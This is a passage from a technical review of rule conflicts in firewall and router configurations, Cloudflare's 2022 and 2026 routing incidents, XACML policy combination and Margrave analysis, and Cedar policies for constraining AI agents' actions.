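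*Wall-PROV* (Al Farooq, Akash and Sarker, 2026) uses "conflicts" and "misconfigurations" interchangeably, although not every conflict is an error. Its formal definition of shadowing requires only that two rules match the same packet and give it different decisions, which is also true of any deliberate exception. The method takes packets from a firewall's log and works out which other rules would have matched them. Its practical advantage is that each conflict it finds comes with a witness, which is a real request that demonstrates the conflict. The method would miss any conflict that no logged packet has triggered.

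Identifying a shadowed rule isn't enough to determine the correct repair, even though shadowing is the clearest of the anomalies. Deleting the rule changes no decision, but if it is a denial, it may be the only written sign that somebody wanted to block the traffic, and the correct repair may be to move it above the rule that shadows it. Cisco's *Duplicate rules in access control policy*, the documentation for a tool that removes shadowed and redundant rules, recommends disabling them first and deleting them later. When the tool removes rules, it names them in a comment on the rule it keeps, which preserves some of the evidence.

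### Overlapping rules in recent networks

In *Tackling Ambiguity in User Intent for LLM-based Network Configuration Synthesis*, Mondal, Bjørner and colleagues (2025) counted overlapping rules in the access control lists of two working networks. These lists hold a router's allow and deny rules, and the first rule that matches applies. In a large cloud provider's network, 69 of the 237 lists (29%) had overlapping rules, and 48 of those had more than 20 overlaps each. One list, which filtered traffic from outside, had more than 100 overlapping pairs. The 237 lists include only those their analysis software could read, and some may have come from the same template.

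In a count of 11,088 rule lists from a university campus, 37.7% contained conflicting rules. More than a quarter of those, about 1,100 lists, had over 20 conflicts. These figures include pairs in which one rule contains the other, such as a rule that allows one connection above a final rule that denies everything. Without such pairs, the share of lists with conflicts falls to 18.6%.

Neither percentage is an error rate. The higher one includes ordinary exceptions. The lower one excludes every pair in which one rule contains the other, which removes those exceptions but also removes any narrow rule shadowed by a single broad rule above it. The remaining conflicts are mostly correlations, so about one campus list in five has at least one pair of rules whose intended order a reader cannot work out from the rules alone.

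The older audits used different units, so we can't tell from the figures whether firewalls have improved. Wool counted types of error per firewall, while Mondal and colleagues counted lists with at least one conflict. All the inconsistencies FIREMAN found were in one of 12 lists, but 12 is too few to compare with 11,088. FireMon reports that over 10% of rules are redundant or shadowed, but it doesn't separate the two, so we can't tell how many rules fail to do what their writers wanted. FireMon also reports that 60% of company firewalls fail its most serious compliance checks. This measure is closer to Wool's and may have the same bias if the data comes from FireMon's customers.

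### Adding rules with a language model

Researchers have begun to use language models to turn administrators' plain-English requests into firewall or router rules. Each new rule has to fit into a list that may already contain dozens of conflicts.

One option is to have the model check for conflicts itself. Zhang, Hu and Gu (*NetInspector*, 2026) tested this on 2,224 synthetic requests, 437 of which violated an existing policy. Models fine-tuned for the task missed 35–48% of the violations. Zhang and colleagues attribute this more to missing facts than to poor logic. For instance, a model that had lost track of which users belonged to which group could miss that a request about one group broke a rule about a larger one. When they made the model look up such facts before deciding, the share it missed fell by more than 30 percentage points. The models in the first tests were from the GPT-4 generation,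 and current ones would probably miss fewer.

A second option is to let the model write the rule and have ordinary software look for conflicts. Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) took this approach with Xumi, a system described in *Automating Conflict-Aware ACL Configurations with Natural Language Intents*. They found that checking only for overlaps raises many false alarms. Suppose an operator wants to deny all traffic from data centre 2. An existing rule permits web traffic from anywhere to data centre 3, but a rule above it already denies everything from data centre 2 to data centre 3. An overlap check would report a conflict between the new rule and the permission, even though the permission never applied to that traffic and the new rule changes nothing there. Xumi avoids these false alarms by first subtracting from each existing rule the packets that earlier rules match, much as FIREMAN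 does with its undecided set. It also ignores conflicts on routers that the traffic never passes through. On average it was 3.3 times as accurate as a plain overlap check, but the networks were synthetic and the existing rules randomly generated, so the advantage in a real network could be quite different.

With Xumi, the operator chooses between the old decision and the new one, because the right answer may depend on business considerations that no fixed method covers. New rules go at the top of the list, as is usual, and the operator can specify traffic that should keep its existing treatment. Ding and colleagues also spoke to a university network operator who had given up on finding conflicts in advance and fixed them only when users complained. This approach tends to leave wrongly allowed traffic unnoticed.

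Mondal and colleagues focus on where the new rule should go. They argue that even a perfect model could not work this out from a request that doesn't mention the existing rules, because the request is ambiguous. In their prototype, Clarify, a model writes the new rule in isolation, and the user checks a short formal summary of what it should do. Analysis software then verifies that the rule matches the summary. Clarify compares the list with the new rule at the top and at the bottom, and finds an input that the two versions treat differently. In one example, the new rule permits routes to a certain block of addresses, while an existing rule denies all routes that originate from a particular network. Clarify shows the user a route that matches both rules, asks whether to permit or deny it, and uses the answer to place the new rule.

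The prototype can place a new rule only at the top or bottom of the list, and Mondal and colleagues tested it on one small invented network. For longer lists, they describe a binary search over the existing rules that overlap with the new one. The user answers a question about the middle rule, which eliminates half of the possible positions, and the process repeats. A new rule that overlapped with 100 others would need about seven questions.

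This assumes that some position in the list gives the user what they want. If a new rule should override rule 3 but give way to rule 8, no position works, because any place above rule 3 is also above rule 8. If the first question is about rule 3, the search continues only above it, so the user never gets a question about rule 8 and the new rule overrides it.

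## The Cloudflare outage of June 2022

A misplaced rule can cause damage within minutes of taking effect. On 21 June 2022 Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic between websites and their visitors, deployed a routing policy with its terms in the wrong order and took 19 of its data centres offline. These made up only 4% of its network but were among its busiest, and the outage affected about half of all requests between 06:27 and 07:42 UTC. Cloudflare published its account, *Cloudflare outage on June 21, 2022* (Strickx and Hartman, 2022), the same day and included the text of the change.

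### How a network decides what to advertise

Networks on the Internet use a protocol called BGP to tell each other which addresses they can deliver traffic to. They announce, or "advertise", these addresses in blocks of neighbouring addresses called prefixes. If a network stops advertising a prefix, which is called withdrawing it, other networks lose their route to those addresses.

A route advertisement policy determines which prefixes a router advertises to its neighbours. It is a list of terms, each with conditions and actions. Cloudflare's account shows the policy in Juniper's configuration format. Juniper's *How a Routing Policy Is Evaluated* explains that the router tries the terms in sequence and stops at the first matching term that accepts or rejects the route. This is first-match evaluation, except that a matching term may instead take another action, such as labelling the route,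 and pass it on to the next term.

### Two terms below the reject

The change was supposed to add some informational labels to Cloudflare's site-local prefixes. Servers in a data centre use these addresses to communicate with each other and to fetch pages from customers' own web servers. On most routers the change did only that. The 19 data centres had a newer design, with an extra layer of routers called spines, and on the spines the change also reordered a policy. In simplified form, the old policy was:

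1. Advertise the site-local prefixes.
2. Advertise several other groups of prefixes.
3. Reject everything else.

The new policy was:

1. Advertise several other groups of prefixes.
2. Reject everything else.
3. Advertise the site-local prefixes, with the new labels.

The real policy has two site-local terms, one for IPv4 and one for IPv6, and seven terms for the other groups. The rejecting term, REJECT-THE-REST, has no conditions, so it matches every route that reaches it. It was originally a general rule with exceptions above it, but the reordering moved both site-local terms below it. REJECT-THE-REST then shadowed them, and the spines withdrew the site-local prefixes.

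Strickx and Hartman do not explain why the terms changed places. Juniper's *Example*, a short guide to adding terms, warns that a new term goes to the end of the list unless the engineer uses a separate command to place it. An engineer who omits that command can easily put a term below a final reject, but Cloudflare has not said that this happened in the outage.

Servers in the affected data centres could no longer reach customers' web servers. The system that spreads work between servers also failed, so small groups of machines received as much traffic as the largest groups and became overloaded. Engineers also lost direct access to these locations and needed backup procedures to get in and undo the change. They found the cause at 06:58, 31 minutes after the outage began. Undoing the change everywhere took another 44 minutes, partly because engineers overwrote each other's repairs and the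 fault kept coming back.

### Why the safeguards missed it

The change had gone through a dry run, a review by several engineers and a staged rollout.

A dry run works out what a change would do without applying it. Strickx and Hartman do not describe what Cloudflare's dry run produced. If it produced only the new configuration and a list of altered lines, it could not have revealed the withdrawal. The new policy was valid, and a router will accept a term that can never take effect.

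The reviewers' difficulty is easier to reconstruct, because the account includes the text comparison for a spine. These are the lines that mattered:

```
!    term REJECT-THE-REST { ... }
!    term 4-ADV-SITE-LOCALS { ... }
!    term 6-ADV-SITE-LOCALS { ... }
```

An exclamation mark in the comparison means that a term has moved. Ten terms have one, although eight kept their relative order and only the two site-local terms moved past them. The comparison shows the new order but not the old one, and dots replace the contents of each term, so only the name REJECT-THE-REST indicates what that term does. A careful reader could still have noticed that two terms came after it, which would be wrong whatever the old order was. But a reviewer checking for the labels that the change was meant to add would have found them just below, marked with plus signs.

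The exclamation mark is easy to misread. Juniper's *Managing Configurations* lists the symbols for added, removed and unchanged lines but omits the exclamation mark, which appears only in the examples. There it marks both statements that have moved and those that someone has switched off. Pradeep, in *exclamation point in show compare rollback n*, a discussion on Juniper's user forum, explains that older versions of the software showed every item in a reordered list as removed, then added back in the new order. That output was longer, but it let readers compare the two orders.

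Ordinary text comparisons have a similar weakness. If somebody moves the allow rule above the deny rule in the earlier `git` example, the agent can push under first-match, but the comparison shows only the same line removed in one place and added in another.

Treating every reordering as dangerous would also produce many false alarms. In *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation*, Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues (2025) examined 800 route policies from a large cloud provider and found overlapping terms in 140. In the other 660, no route matched more than one term, so their order made no difference. A reviewer who has seen many harmless reorderings has some reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

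The staged rollout began at 03:56 at a location with the older design. At 06:17 it reached Cloudflare's busiest locations, except for those with the newer design. Nothing went wrong at either stage, but neither tested the reordering, which affected only the spines in the newer design. The last stage began at 06:27 and took all 19 data centres offline. Strickx and Hartman attribute the failure to steps that were too large, and add that the plan left the newer design until the end. Either problem alone would have been less serious. If one data centre with the newer design had received the change first, the engineers would have seen it fail before the change reached the other 18.

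### What Cloudflare promised to change

Cloudflare announced three kinds of remedy:

- **Process:** tests and deployment steps specific to the newer design.
- **Architecture:** a redesign of the policy to prevent an accidental wrong order.
- **Automation:** software that enforces better staging, and an automatic "commit-confirm" rollback, in which a router returns to its old configuration unless someone confirms the new one in time.

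The rollback is particularly useful for this kind of fault because it works even when engineers can't reach the router. Strickx and Hartman expected the rollback to shorten an outage and expected better staging to limit its extent. Neither measure finds the error before deployment. The redesign could prevent the error, but they don't explain how the new policy would work.

In a 2026 post, Cloudflare reports that it now rolls out most internal configuration changes in stages, while software monitors the network's health and can reverse a faulty change. This should catch a repeat of the 2022 error quickly, provided an early stage includes every design the change will reach.

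### Comparing decisions instead of text

The alternative to comparing the text of two policies is to compare their decisions. If $F_{\text{old}}$ and $F_{\text{new}}$ are the two versions of the policy, the routes that the change withdraws are

$$\{r : F_{\text{old}}(r) = \text{advertise and } F_{\text{new}}(r) = \text{reject}\},$$

and swapping the two decisions gives the routes that it newly advertises. Access-control researchers call this change-impact analysis. For the spines, the second set would have been empty and the first would have contained the site-local prefixes. A reviewer would have read that the router was about to stop advertising them, with no need to interpret exclamation marks.

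This method was more than twenty years old at the time of the outage. In *Algorithms for Analysing Firewall and Router Access Lists*, Hazelhurst described a program that converts the old and new rule lists into binary decision diagrams and computes which packets the change newly allows and which it newly denies. Hazelhurst lists checking a change in rule order as one of its uses. Converting a real list of about 430 rules took roughly 20 seconds on a computer of the time.

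A person usually has to judge whether the differences in such a comparison are intended. In June 2022 a program could have done this, because the change was supposed to add labels without altering what any router advertised. Both sets should have been empty, and a program could have blocked the change because one wasn't, without anyone first writing down the purpose of each term.

A program could also have found the error from the new policy alone. A term below an unconditional reject is the simplest case of shadowing, and tools like FIREMAN were built to find it, although in firewall rules rather than route policies. Comparing the new policy with the old one would also show which prefixes would disappear from the Internet.

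Batfish, an open-source tool that models a network from its configuration files, can compare both the text and the behaviour of configurations. Batfish's *Uncovering Configuration and Behavior Drift* shows that the two comparisons can give different results. In one example, an engineer adds a line to an access list, but no decision changes because an existing line already permits the same traffic. In another, an engineer renames a group of neighbouring routers, and a neighbour in that group loses the policies that controlled which routes it could send and receive, but the text comparison shows only the new name.

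Engineers can also have Batfish search for a route that breaks a stated requirement. Batfish's *Analyzing BGP Route Policies* gives an example that searches for any of the network's own addresses that the outgoing policy would reject. The same search on Cloudflare's spines would have found a site-local prefix that the policy rejected. The guide also shows why a few tests are not enough. Two routers are supposed to refuse all private addresses, and both refuse the one in the test, but a search of the whole private range finds another that one of the routers accepts.

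A single example may not show the full extent of a fault. Tang, Kakarla and colleagues (2021), in *Campion*, describe a program that reports every difference between two router configurations, along with the affected prefixes and the lines responsible. They tried it on two university routers that were supposed to apply the same policy. One rejected routes that had either of two labels, whereas the other rejected only routes that had both. The routers also differed in the size of the address blocks they rejected. Both errors had existed for nearly three years, and a network operator thought it highly unlikely that anyone would have found them by reading the files. An older tool gave one example route at a time, and it took seven examples to cover all the address ranges affected by the address-block error.

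Tang and colleagues also report that Campion was used before deployment, when a cloud provider was replacing 30 routers with another manufacturer's models and had to translate the configurations by hand. Campion found four errors in the translations, one of which could have caused a severe outage.

These tools depend on accurately modelling each router's behavior. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) names fidelity as one of the main challenges in developing Batfish. Engineers also have to compare the right configurations. A comparison on one of Cloudflare's older routers would have shown no change in what the router advertised, for the same reason that the first stages of the rollout revealed no problem.

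### The route leak of January 2026

Cloudflare made the opposite kind of error on 22 January 2026, when a router in Miami advertised routes that it should have kept internal. *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (Herdes and Strickx, 2026) traces the leak to a change that removed a list of a Bogotá data centre's prefixes, which Miami no longer needed to advertise. The list was a condition in several terms, and a route matches a term only if it meets all of the term's conditions. In the term quoted in the report, removing the list left only the condition that the route be "internal". This matched every IPv6 route that Cloudflare passes between its own routers, including routes learned from other networks.

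The leak lasted from 20:25 to 20:50 UTC. Other networks sent traffic to Miami that was unrelated to Cloudflare or its customers. This congested the link between Miami and Atlanta, which slowed some customers' traffic and caused packet loss. Filters on Cloudflare's routers discarded much of the unwanted traffic, about 12 gigabits per second at the peak.

The order of the terms played no part in this error, so a search for shadowed terms would not have found it. The text comparison showed nine removed lines, all naming the Bogotá list, and the change looked like a routine cleanup of obsolete lines. Comparing the policy's decisions before and after the change would have shown many newly advertised routes, when there should have been none.

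Herdes and Strickx note that the outage resembled one in July 2020, when engineers trying to move traffic away from Atlanta switched off a term's prefix list instead of the whole term (Cloudflare, 2020). The Atlanta router then attracted traffic from across Cloudflare's private network, and total traffic fell by about half for 27 minutes. The diff for that change was a single line, with the same exclamation mark that indicated a reordering in 2022.

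After the 2026 leak, Cloudflare said it would add terms that explicitly reject routes learned from other networks. It also planned to check policy changes automatically for "empty or erroneous" terms. Checking only for empty terms would have missed this leak, because the term that Herdes and Strickx print still had a condition. To flag the term as erroneous, the check would need a record of the routes Miami was supposed to advertise or had advertised before.

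## XACML and the combination of policies from several authors

Cloudflare's engineers were changing a single policy, but in many organisations the rules that apply to one request come from several people who may never see each other's work. For *Real life challenges in access-control management*, Bauer, Cranor and colleagues (2009) interviewed 13 administrators who managed access to files or buildings. They found that several people make and implement access policies, and that existing technology handles this poorly.

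XACML is a standard language for writing and combining access policies. OASIS, a technical standards consortium, released the first version in 2003. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) describes a large company whose information systems, human resources, legal and finance departments each manage part of the security policy. Someone has to decide what happens when the parts disagree.

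### Policies inside policy sets

An XACML rule has a condition and an effect, either Permit or Deny. A policy contains rules, and a policy set contains policies or other policy sets. Each policy and policy set has its own combining rule, which XACML calls a combining algorithm. A department can therefore use one algorithm within its own policies while the company uses another to combine policies from different departments. Policies and policy sets also have a target, a condition that determines which requests they apply to.

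The standard describes four main algorithms:

- **Deny-overrides:** any Deny beats every Permit.
- **Permit-overrides:** any Permit beats every Deny.
- **First-applicable:** first-match, which here can apply to whole policies as well as rules.
- **Only-one-applicable:** if exactly one policy's target matches, that policy decides. If several match, the result is an error. This algorithm joins policies, not rules.

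Suppose a company uses an agent to free up storage space. The storage team writes a policy that permits the agent to delete files more than a year old. The legal team writes another that denies deletion of any file under legal hold, meaning the company must keep it as possible evidence in a court case. Each policy does what its team wants. The table shows the joint decision, assuming each policy's target is as narrow as its rule.

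| Combining algorithm | Old file, no hold | Old file, on hold | New file, on hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Permit | Deny | Deny |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | Permit | Deny |
| First-applicable, storage policy first | Permit | Permit | Deny |
| First-applicable, legal policy first | Permit | Deny | Deny |
| Only-one-applicable | Permit | Indeterminate (error) | Deny |

The agent can destroy evidence under permit-overrides, or under first-applicable if the storage policy comes first. Neither team would find the fault by testing its own policy, because the fault is in the choice of combining algorithm or policy order.

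Deny-overrides suits this company because a legal hold must apply regardless of what other teams permit. It is the only method the policy language Cedar allows. The disadvantage is that no team can make an exception to another team's denial, even a mistaken one. XACML policies can also attach obligations to a decision, such as notifying the legal team. Because the engine may stop at the first Deny, the order of policies can affect which obligations apply, though not the decision itself.

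Permit-overrides is better when wrongly refusing access is worse than wrongly granting it. A hospital might want emergency doctors to be able to open any patient's record, whatever the rules of an individual ward. Every permission that applies takes effect, but one overly broad permission overrides every denial wherever the two overlap.

First-applicable can express exceptions to both permit and deny rules, and it suits an organisation where one department clearly outranks another. But somebody has to choose the order, and a careless choice can shadow a department's entire policy.

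Only-one-applicable makes sense when departments are supposed to control separate resources, so that any overlap is a mistake. It reports the overlap as an error instead of resolving it, even when the overlapping policies agree, because it checks only their targets. If both teams in the example had used the target "all deletions", every deletion would produce an error. OASIS removed this algorithm from its 2024 draft of XACML 4.0, which also merges policies and policy sets into one construct. *Access-Control Policies via Belnap Logic* (2008) analyses a language whose policies return "grant", "deny", "conflict" or "undefined". This language also exposes conflicts, but its separate "conflict" result distinguishes a disagreement between authors from a technical failure.

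### NotApplicable and Indeterminate

An XACML policy returns NotApplicable when none of its rules apply to the request, and Indeterminate when an error prevents a decision. Both results affect the outcome when policies are combined.

Tschantz and Krishnamurthi (2006), in *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages*, point out that a department may want to prohibit some requests and have no opinion about others. If its policy returns Deny for both, other departments can't tell them apart. Suppose the storage team's policy permits the agent to delete files that are at least a year old and ends with "deny all other deletions". In a system that refuses by default, this last line changes nothing as long as the storage team's policy is the only one. Later the privacy team adds a policy that permits the agent to delete a customer's file at the customer's request. Under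 deny-overrides, the storage team's last line blocks every such deletion if the file is less than a year old.

The storage team should leave out that line, so that its policy returns NotApplicable, and the company should set the default once for everyone. XACML's deny-unless-permit algorithm does this by returning Permit if any policy does and Deny otherwise. OASIS describes it as particularly useful at the top level, because it always gives a definite answer. But a Permit also overrides any Deny, so if the company applied the algorithm directly to the three teams' policies, the agent could again delete old files under legal hold. The company therefore needs an inner policy set that combines the three policies with deny-overrides, and an outer set that contains only the inner one and uses deny-unless-permit.

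When a rule cannot be evaluated, XACML returns an Indeterminate result that records what the rule could have decided. Suppose the register of legal holds is offline when the agent tries to delete an old file. The legal team's rule could only have returned Deny, so its result is Indeterminate{D}. The storage policy returns Permit. Deny-overrides then returns Indeterminate{DP}, meaning the decision could have been Deny or Permit, and the outer set turns this into Deny, so the file is not deleted. If the failed rule could only have returned Permit, and another policy had already permitted the request, deny-overrides would return Permit, because the failed rule could not have changed the result.

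Other algorithms are less strict. Permit-unless-deny returns Permit unless some policy returns Deny, so it treats the failed check as if the legal team had no objection, and the agent deletes the file. The legal team's deny rule was correct and no other rule shadowed it. A test would have shown the right decision if the register had been online at the time.

If no outer set converts these results, the program that enforces the decision must handle them. OASIS defines a "deny-biased" program, which refuses access unless the result is Permit, and a "permit-biased" one, which allows access unless the result is Deny. The same policy can therefore block access to a file in one application and allow it in another.

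### What a new rule or a missing fact can change

When several people contribute rules, each of them would like to know whether a new rule could undo an existing one. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi give a precise form to this question. They treat Permit as a granting decision and all other results as non-granting, and write $d \le d'$ unless $d$ grants access and $d'$ does not. A combining rule $\oplus$ is **monotonic** if inserting another policy $p'$ anywhere in the list never removes a permission:

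$$\oplus(p_1, \dots, p_n)(q) \le \oplus(p_1, \dots, p_i, p', p_{i+1}, \dots, p_n)(q)$$

for every request $q$. A language is monotonic if all its combining rules are.

A separate property concerns the facts in a request, such as the user's role. Write $q \sqsubseteq q'$ if $q'$ contains all the facts in $q$ and possibly more. A language is **safe** if, for every policy $p$,

$$q \sqsubseteq q' \implies p(q) \le p(q').$$

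In a safe policy language, adding facts to a request can gain the requester a permission but never lose them one, so leaving out a fact can't get anyone access that the full request wouldn't.

Tschantz and Krishnamurthi prove that a core subset of XACML has neither property, using a policy of two rules under first-applicable:

1. Deny doctors access to the log.
2. Permit everyone access to the log.

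Without rule 1, a doctor can open the log. Adding rule 1 removes that permission, so the language is not monotonic. With both rules in place, a request that doesn't mention the user's role matches only rule 2 and gets a Permit. Adding the fact that the user is a doctor changes the decision to Deny, so the language is not safe either. If the program that assembles requests doesn't look up roles, doctors can open the log despite rule 1.

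Deny rules are the cause in both cases. If every rule grants permission when certain facts are present, adding rules or facts can only add matches, and every match is a Permit. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi suggest removing deny rules as one way to make a safe variant of XACML.

This would not help the legal team much, because without deny rules the team could no longer protect held files itself and would have to ask every team that writes permissions to add "unless the file is on hold". That condition tests for the absence of a fact, which makes the language unsafe again, because a request that omits the hold looks the same as one for a file without a hold. A stricter design would require the request to include the fact that there is no hold. XACML similarly lets policy authors mark a fact as required, so that its absence causes an error. The same precaution makes sense for an agent whose policy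 depends on labels supplied by a model, since the model may omit one.

Core XACML does have a third property, independent composition, which means that the joint decision depends only on the request and each part's decision about it. An administrator can therefore work out the result from each department's decision on a particular request. Some languages based on formal logic lack this property. Suppose one rule lets students read a log, another lets non-students read it, and a request doesn't say whether Bob is a student. Neither rule applies on its own, but together they imply that Bob may read the log.

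### Specificity against denial in a user study

XACML's standard algorithms don't include most-specific-wins, which many people seem to expect when they write a rule for one named person. The study by Reeder and colleagues discussed earlier compared most-specific-wins with the method Windows uses.

Reeder and colleagues' specificity method applies the narrower rule and denies access when neither rule is narrower overall. Windows also applies the rule that is narrower in the files it covers, but when two rules differ only in the people they cover, the denial takes precedence. Reeder and colleagues tested three groups of 18 students from technical subjects, none of whom had worked as a system administrator. One group used the specificity method with a grid that displayed everyone's actual permissions. Another used the Windows method with the same grid, and the third used the Windows method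 with the ordinary Windows interface.

Participants played a teaching assistant managing a music department's file server, which had about 500 users and groups and 500 files and folders. They had about ten minutes of training, which mentioned that rules combine but not exactly how. Six of their 12 tasks involved conflicts. An answer counted as correct only if it achieved the goal without unnecessary changes.

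| Task | Goal | Specificity, grid | Windows method, grid | Windows method and interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | Keep his own permissions after he joins a group that is denied access | 56% | 6% | 0% |
| Kent | Remove his old permissions when he joins a group that is denied access | 50% | 88% | 78% |
| Lance | Deny access when one rule is narrower about the person and the other about the file | 94% | 39% | 0% |
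| Adria | Allow access in the same kind of conflict | 61% | 83% | 39% |
| Jana | Allow access although one of her groups is denied it | 89% | 11% | 44% |
| Pablo | Allow access although one of his groups is denied it | 72% | 22% | 39% |
| All six | | 70% | 42% | 33% |

Comparing the two grid groups isolates the effect of the combining rule. The difference was statistically significant in every task except Adria's.

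The specificity method did worst in Kent's task. Kent had been a teaching assistant with personal permission to read and change the attendance and grade files. After a demotion, Kent joined a student group that was denied access to those files. Under specificity, the old personal permissions outranked the group's denial, and half the participants failed to correct this. The Windows method gave the correct result as soon as Kent joined the group.

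The Windows method did worst when someone needed an exception to a group's denial. Under specificity, one personal rule was enough to make the exception, but under the Windows method a personal permission for Jana had no effect. Participants had to change the group's rule or take Jana out of the group, and either change could affect other people or files.

The Windows method usually favours denials, but in Lance's task it was the more permissive of the two methods, so the task does not fit a simple contrast between favouring specific rules and favouring denials.

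Reeder and colleagues designed two tasks to favour specificity, two to favour the Windows method, and two, Jana's and Pablo's, in which neither method gave the right answer without further work. Most of the overall difference comes from Jana's and Pablo's tasks, where the grid groups averaged 81% with specificity and 17% with the Windows method. On the other four tasks, they averaged about 65% and 54%. The size of specificity's advantage therefore depends on how often people need exceptions like Jana's, and Reeder and colleagues had no data on this.

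They consider the gain in usability worth a "slight security risk" for many applications, as long as the interface displays actual permissions. Half the participants failed Kent's task even with such an interface, which is a reason for caution. For an agent, a forgotten personal permission that survives a new general denial could matter more than a few blocked requests. But people who can't write the exception they need may remove the whole denial.

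### Margrave

People who write policies would find these mistakes more easily if they could see the combined effect of all the rules. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) describes Margrave, a program that calculates this effect for XACML policies.

Margrave gives each value in a policy a yes-or-no variable, such as "the role includes student" or "the action includes assign". It represents each rule as a decision diagram like those in FIREMAN, except that the paths end in Permit, Deny or NotApplicable. To join two rules, Margrave follows both diagrams at once and applies the combining algorithm where the paths end. Under permit-overrides, for instance, a path ends in Permit if either diagram does. Repeating this for policies and policy sets produces one diagram for the whole structure.

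To check a property such as "no student can assign final grades", Margrave takes the set of requests that the policy permits and intersects it with the set of requests in which a student assigns a final grade. If no requests remain, the property holds. Otherwise, each remaining request is a counterexample.

Fisler and colleagues tried this on a simplified university policy that let students receive final grades and let faculty assign them. The property failed in two ways. XACML allows one request to name several actions, so a student could ask to receive and assign a grade at once, and the permission to receive it also allowed the student to assign it. A person could also be both a student and a faculty member. The researchers added constraints stating that each request has one action and one resource, and that nobody holds both roles. Margrave then confirmed the property.

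The next version of the policy added teaching assistants and mistakenly gave them the same rights as faculty. Margrave's change-impact analysis compares two versions by following both diagrams and labelling each path with the old and new decisions. It found eight kinds of request that only the new version permitted, four of which involved final grades. A reader who knew that teaching assistants should have nothing to do with final grades could spot the mistake without writing a formal property. After the researchers corrected the policy, the comparison showed only changes to teaching assistants' access to internal grades.

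Some mistakes are harder to recognise. A later version let the families of faculty members take courses and receive grades. The comparison showed that some of the newly permitted requests came from people who were also faculty, but to understand why, a reader would have to realise that two professors can be married to each other.

Fisler and colleagues also analysed the policy of Continue, a working web application for submitting and reviewing conference papers. Its developers had introduced the policy after testing revealed errors involving people with more than one role. The XACML translation had 50 variables, which allow about a quadrillion combinations, but the diagram needed only 1,268 nodes, which constraints reduced to 817. Margrave took about two seconds to read and convert the policy, and less than a millisecond to check each of 12 properties. Some of the violations it reported came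 from how the researchers had modelled the software, while others appeared to be real bugs. Comparing two versions of the policy took two milliseconds.

These times are short enough for an author to check a policy after every edit. Larger policies could be slower, because in the worst case a diagram grows exponentially with the number of variables. An employee of a large American bank told the researchers that typical policies there had 5 to 20 attribute values and that the upper limit was about 100. A policy at a European bank appeared to need at least 432. Fisler and colleagues were optimistic about policies of these sizes, because engineers regularly use similar diagrams with hundreds of variables to check hardware.

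Change-impact analysis can also be used to generate test requests. Martin and Xie (2007) did this in *Automated Test Generation for Access Control Policies via Change-Impact Analysis*, because handwritten tests often leave parts of a policy untested. Someone still has to specify the correct response to each request.

Margrave covers only part of XACML. It handles deny-overrides, permit-overrides and first-applicable, but its model has no Indeterminate result, so it could not have found the problem with the offline register of legal holds. Its conclusions also depend on the constraints users supply, because it ignores any request that a constraint rules out. The XACML engine still evaluates those requests. If the university later lets a professor enrol in a course, the engine will permit that professor to assign their own final grade, even though Margrave reported no violation.

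## Cedar and policies in which order does not matter

In XACML, someone has to choose a combining algorithm, and a bad choice can let an agent delete files under legal hold even when every team's rules are correct. Cedar, a policy language that Amazon Web Services (AWS) released as open source in May 2023, always combines rules by deny-overrides. A rule's position in the file has no effect, so an error like Cloudflare's, where two terms ended up below a reject, cannot happen in Cedar. Other errors are still possible, but the language is simple enough to translate into logic, so a program can find some of them before deployment.

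### How Cedar reaches a decision

A Cedar rule starts with `permit` or `forbid`, names who may act, what they may do and on what, and can add conditions with `when` and `unless`. (Cedar's documentation calls each rule a "policy" and the whole collection a "policy set".) Here are two rules for a shop's customer-service agent:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount < 100 };

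forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount < 500 };
```

The engine allows a request if at least one permit matches it and no forbid does. If $P_1, \dots, P_m$ are the sets of requests that the permits match, and $F_1, \dots, F_n$ are the sets that the forbids match, then

$$\text{Allowed} = (P_1 \cup \dots \cup P_m) \setminus (F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_n).$$

A union is the same in any order, so moving a rule cannot change a decision. A request that no permit matches is outside the union of the permits, so it is denied by default.

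If a rule raises an error during evaluation, Cedar skips that rule, reports the error and decides from the others. Skipping a forbid can let through an action that the rule was meant to block, while skipping a permit can only block something. For example, suppose a rule forbids deleting a file when `resource.onHold` is true, and one file's record has no `onHold` field. Reading the missing field raises an error, so Cedar skips the forbid, and any matching permit lets the agent delete the file.

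Cedar's validator catches many such errors in advance by comparing the rules with a schema, a list of the actions and fields that exist. It would require the policy author to check that an optional field is present before reading it. But a rule that forbids deletion when the field is present and true still doesn't match the incomplete record. As in XACML, it is safer to require a statement that there is no hold.

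### Faults that remain

One rule permits refunds below $100 and the other forbids refunds below $500, so the forbid cancels everything the permit allows and the agent can't issue any refunds. The policy writer probably meant to forbid refunds above $500 and typed `<` instead of `>`. The forbid shadows the permit, and reordering the rules wouldn't help. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives a similar example with refunds for gold-tier customers.

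Some rules can never match anything. In another of AWS's examples, a permit requires a customer's tier to be both gold and platinum, because the author wrote "and" instead of "or". The rule never allows a refund, so someone will probably complain. The same mistake in a forbid would be harder to notice, because the rule would never block anything.

A permit can also be too broad. AWS gives an example that applies to orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, which is every order. A program can detect this because the condition is always true. But if an author writes a limit of $5,000 instead of $500, the rule is valid, has an effect and contradicts nothing, so only someone who knows the intended limit can tell it is wrong.

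### Turning a policy into a formula

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a formula with unknowns, such as numbers, pieces of text and true-or-false values. It looks for values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. Given "$x < 100$ and not $x < 500$", it proves that no such number exists. A program can use this result to discover that the forbid cancels the refund permit.

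FIREMAN and Margrave used decision diagrams built from a fixed number of yes-or-no variables. An SMT solver works directly with numbers and text, which suits the arguments of an agent's tool calls better. Cedar has no loops and keeps no memory between requests, partly to keep SMT analysis possible. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives decidable policy comparison as a reason for adopting Cedar in OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents. Decidable here means that a program can always determine how two policies differ.

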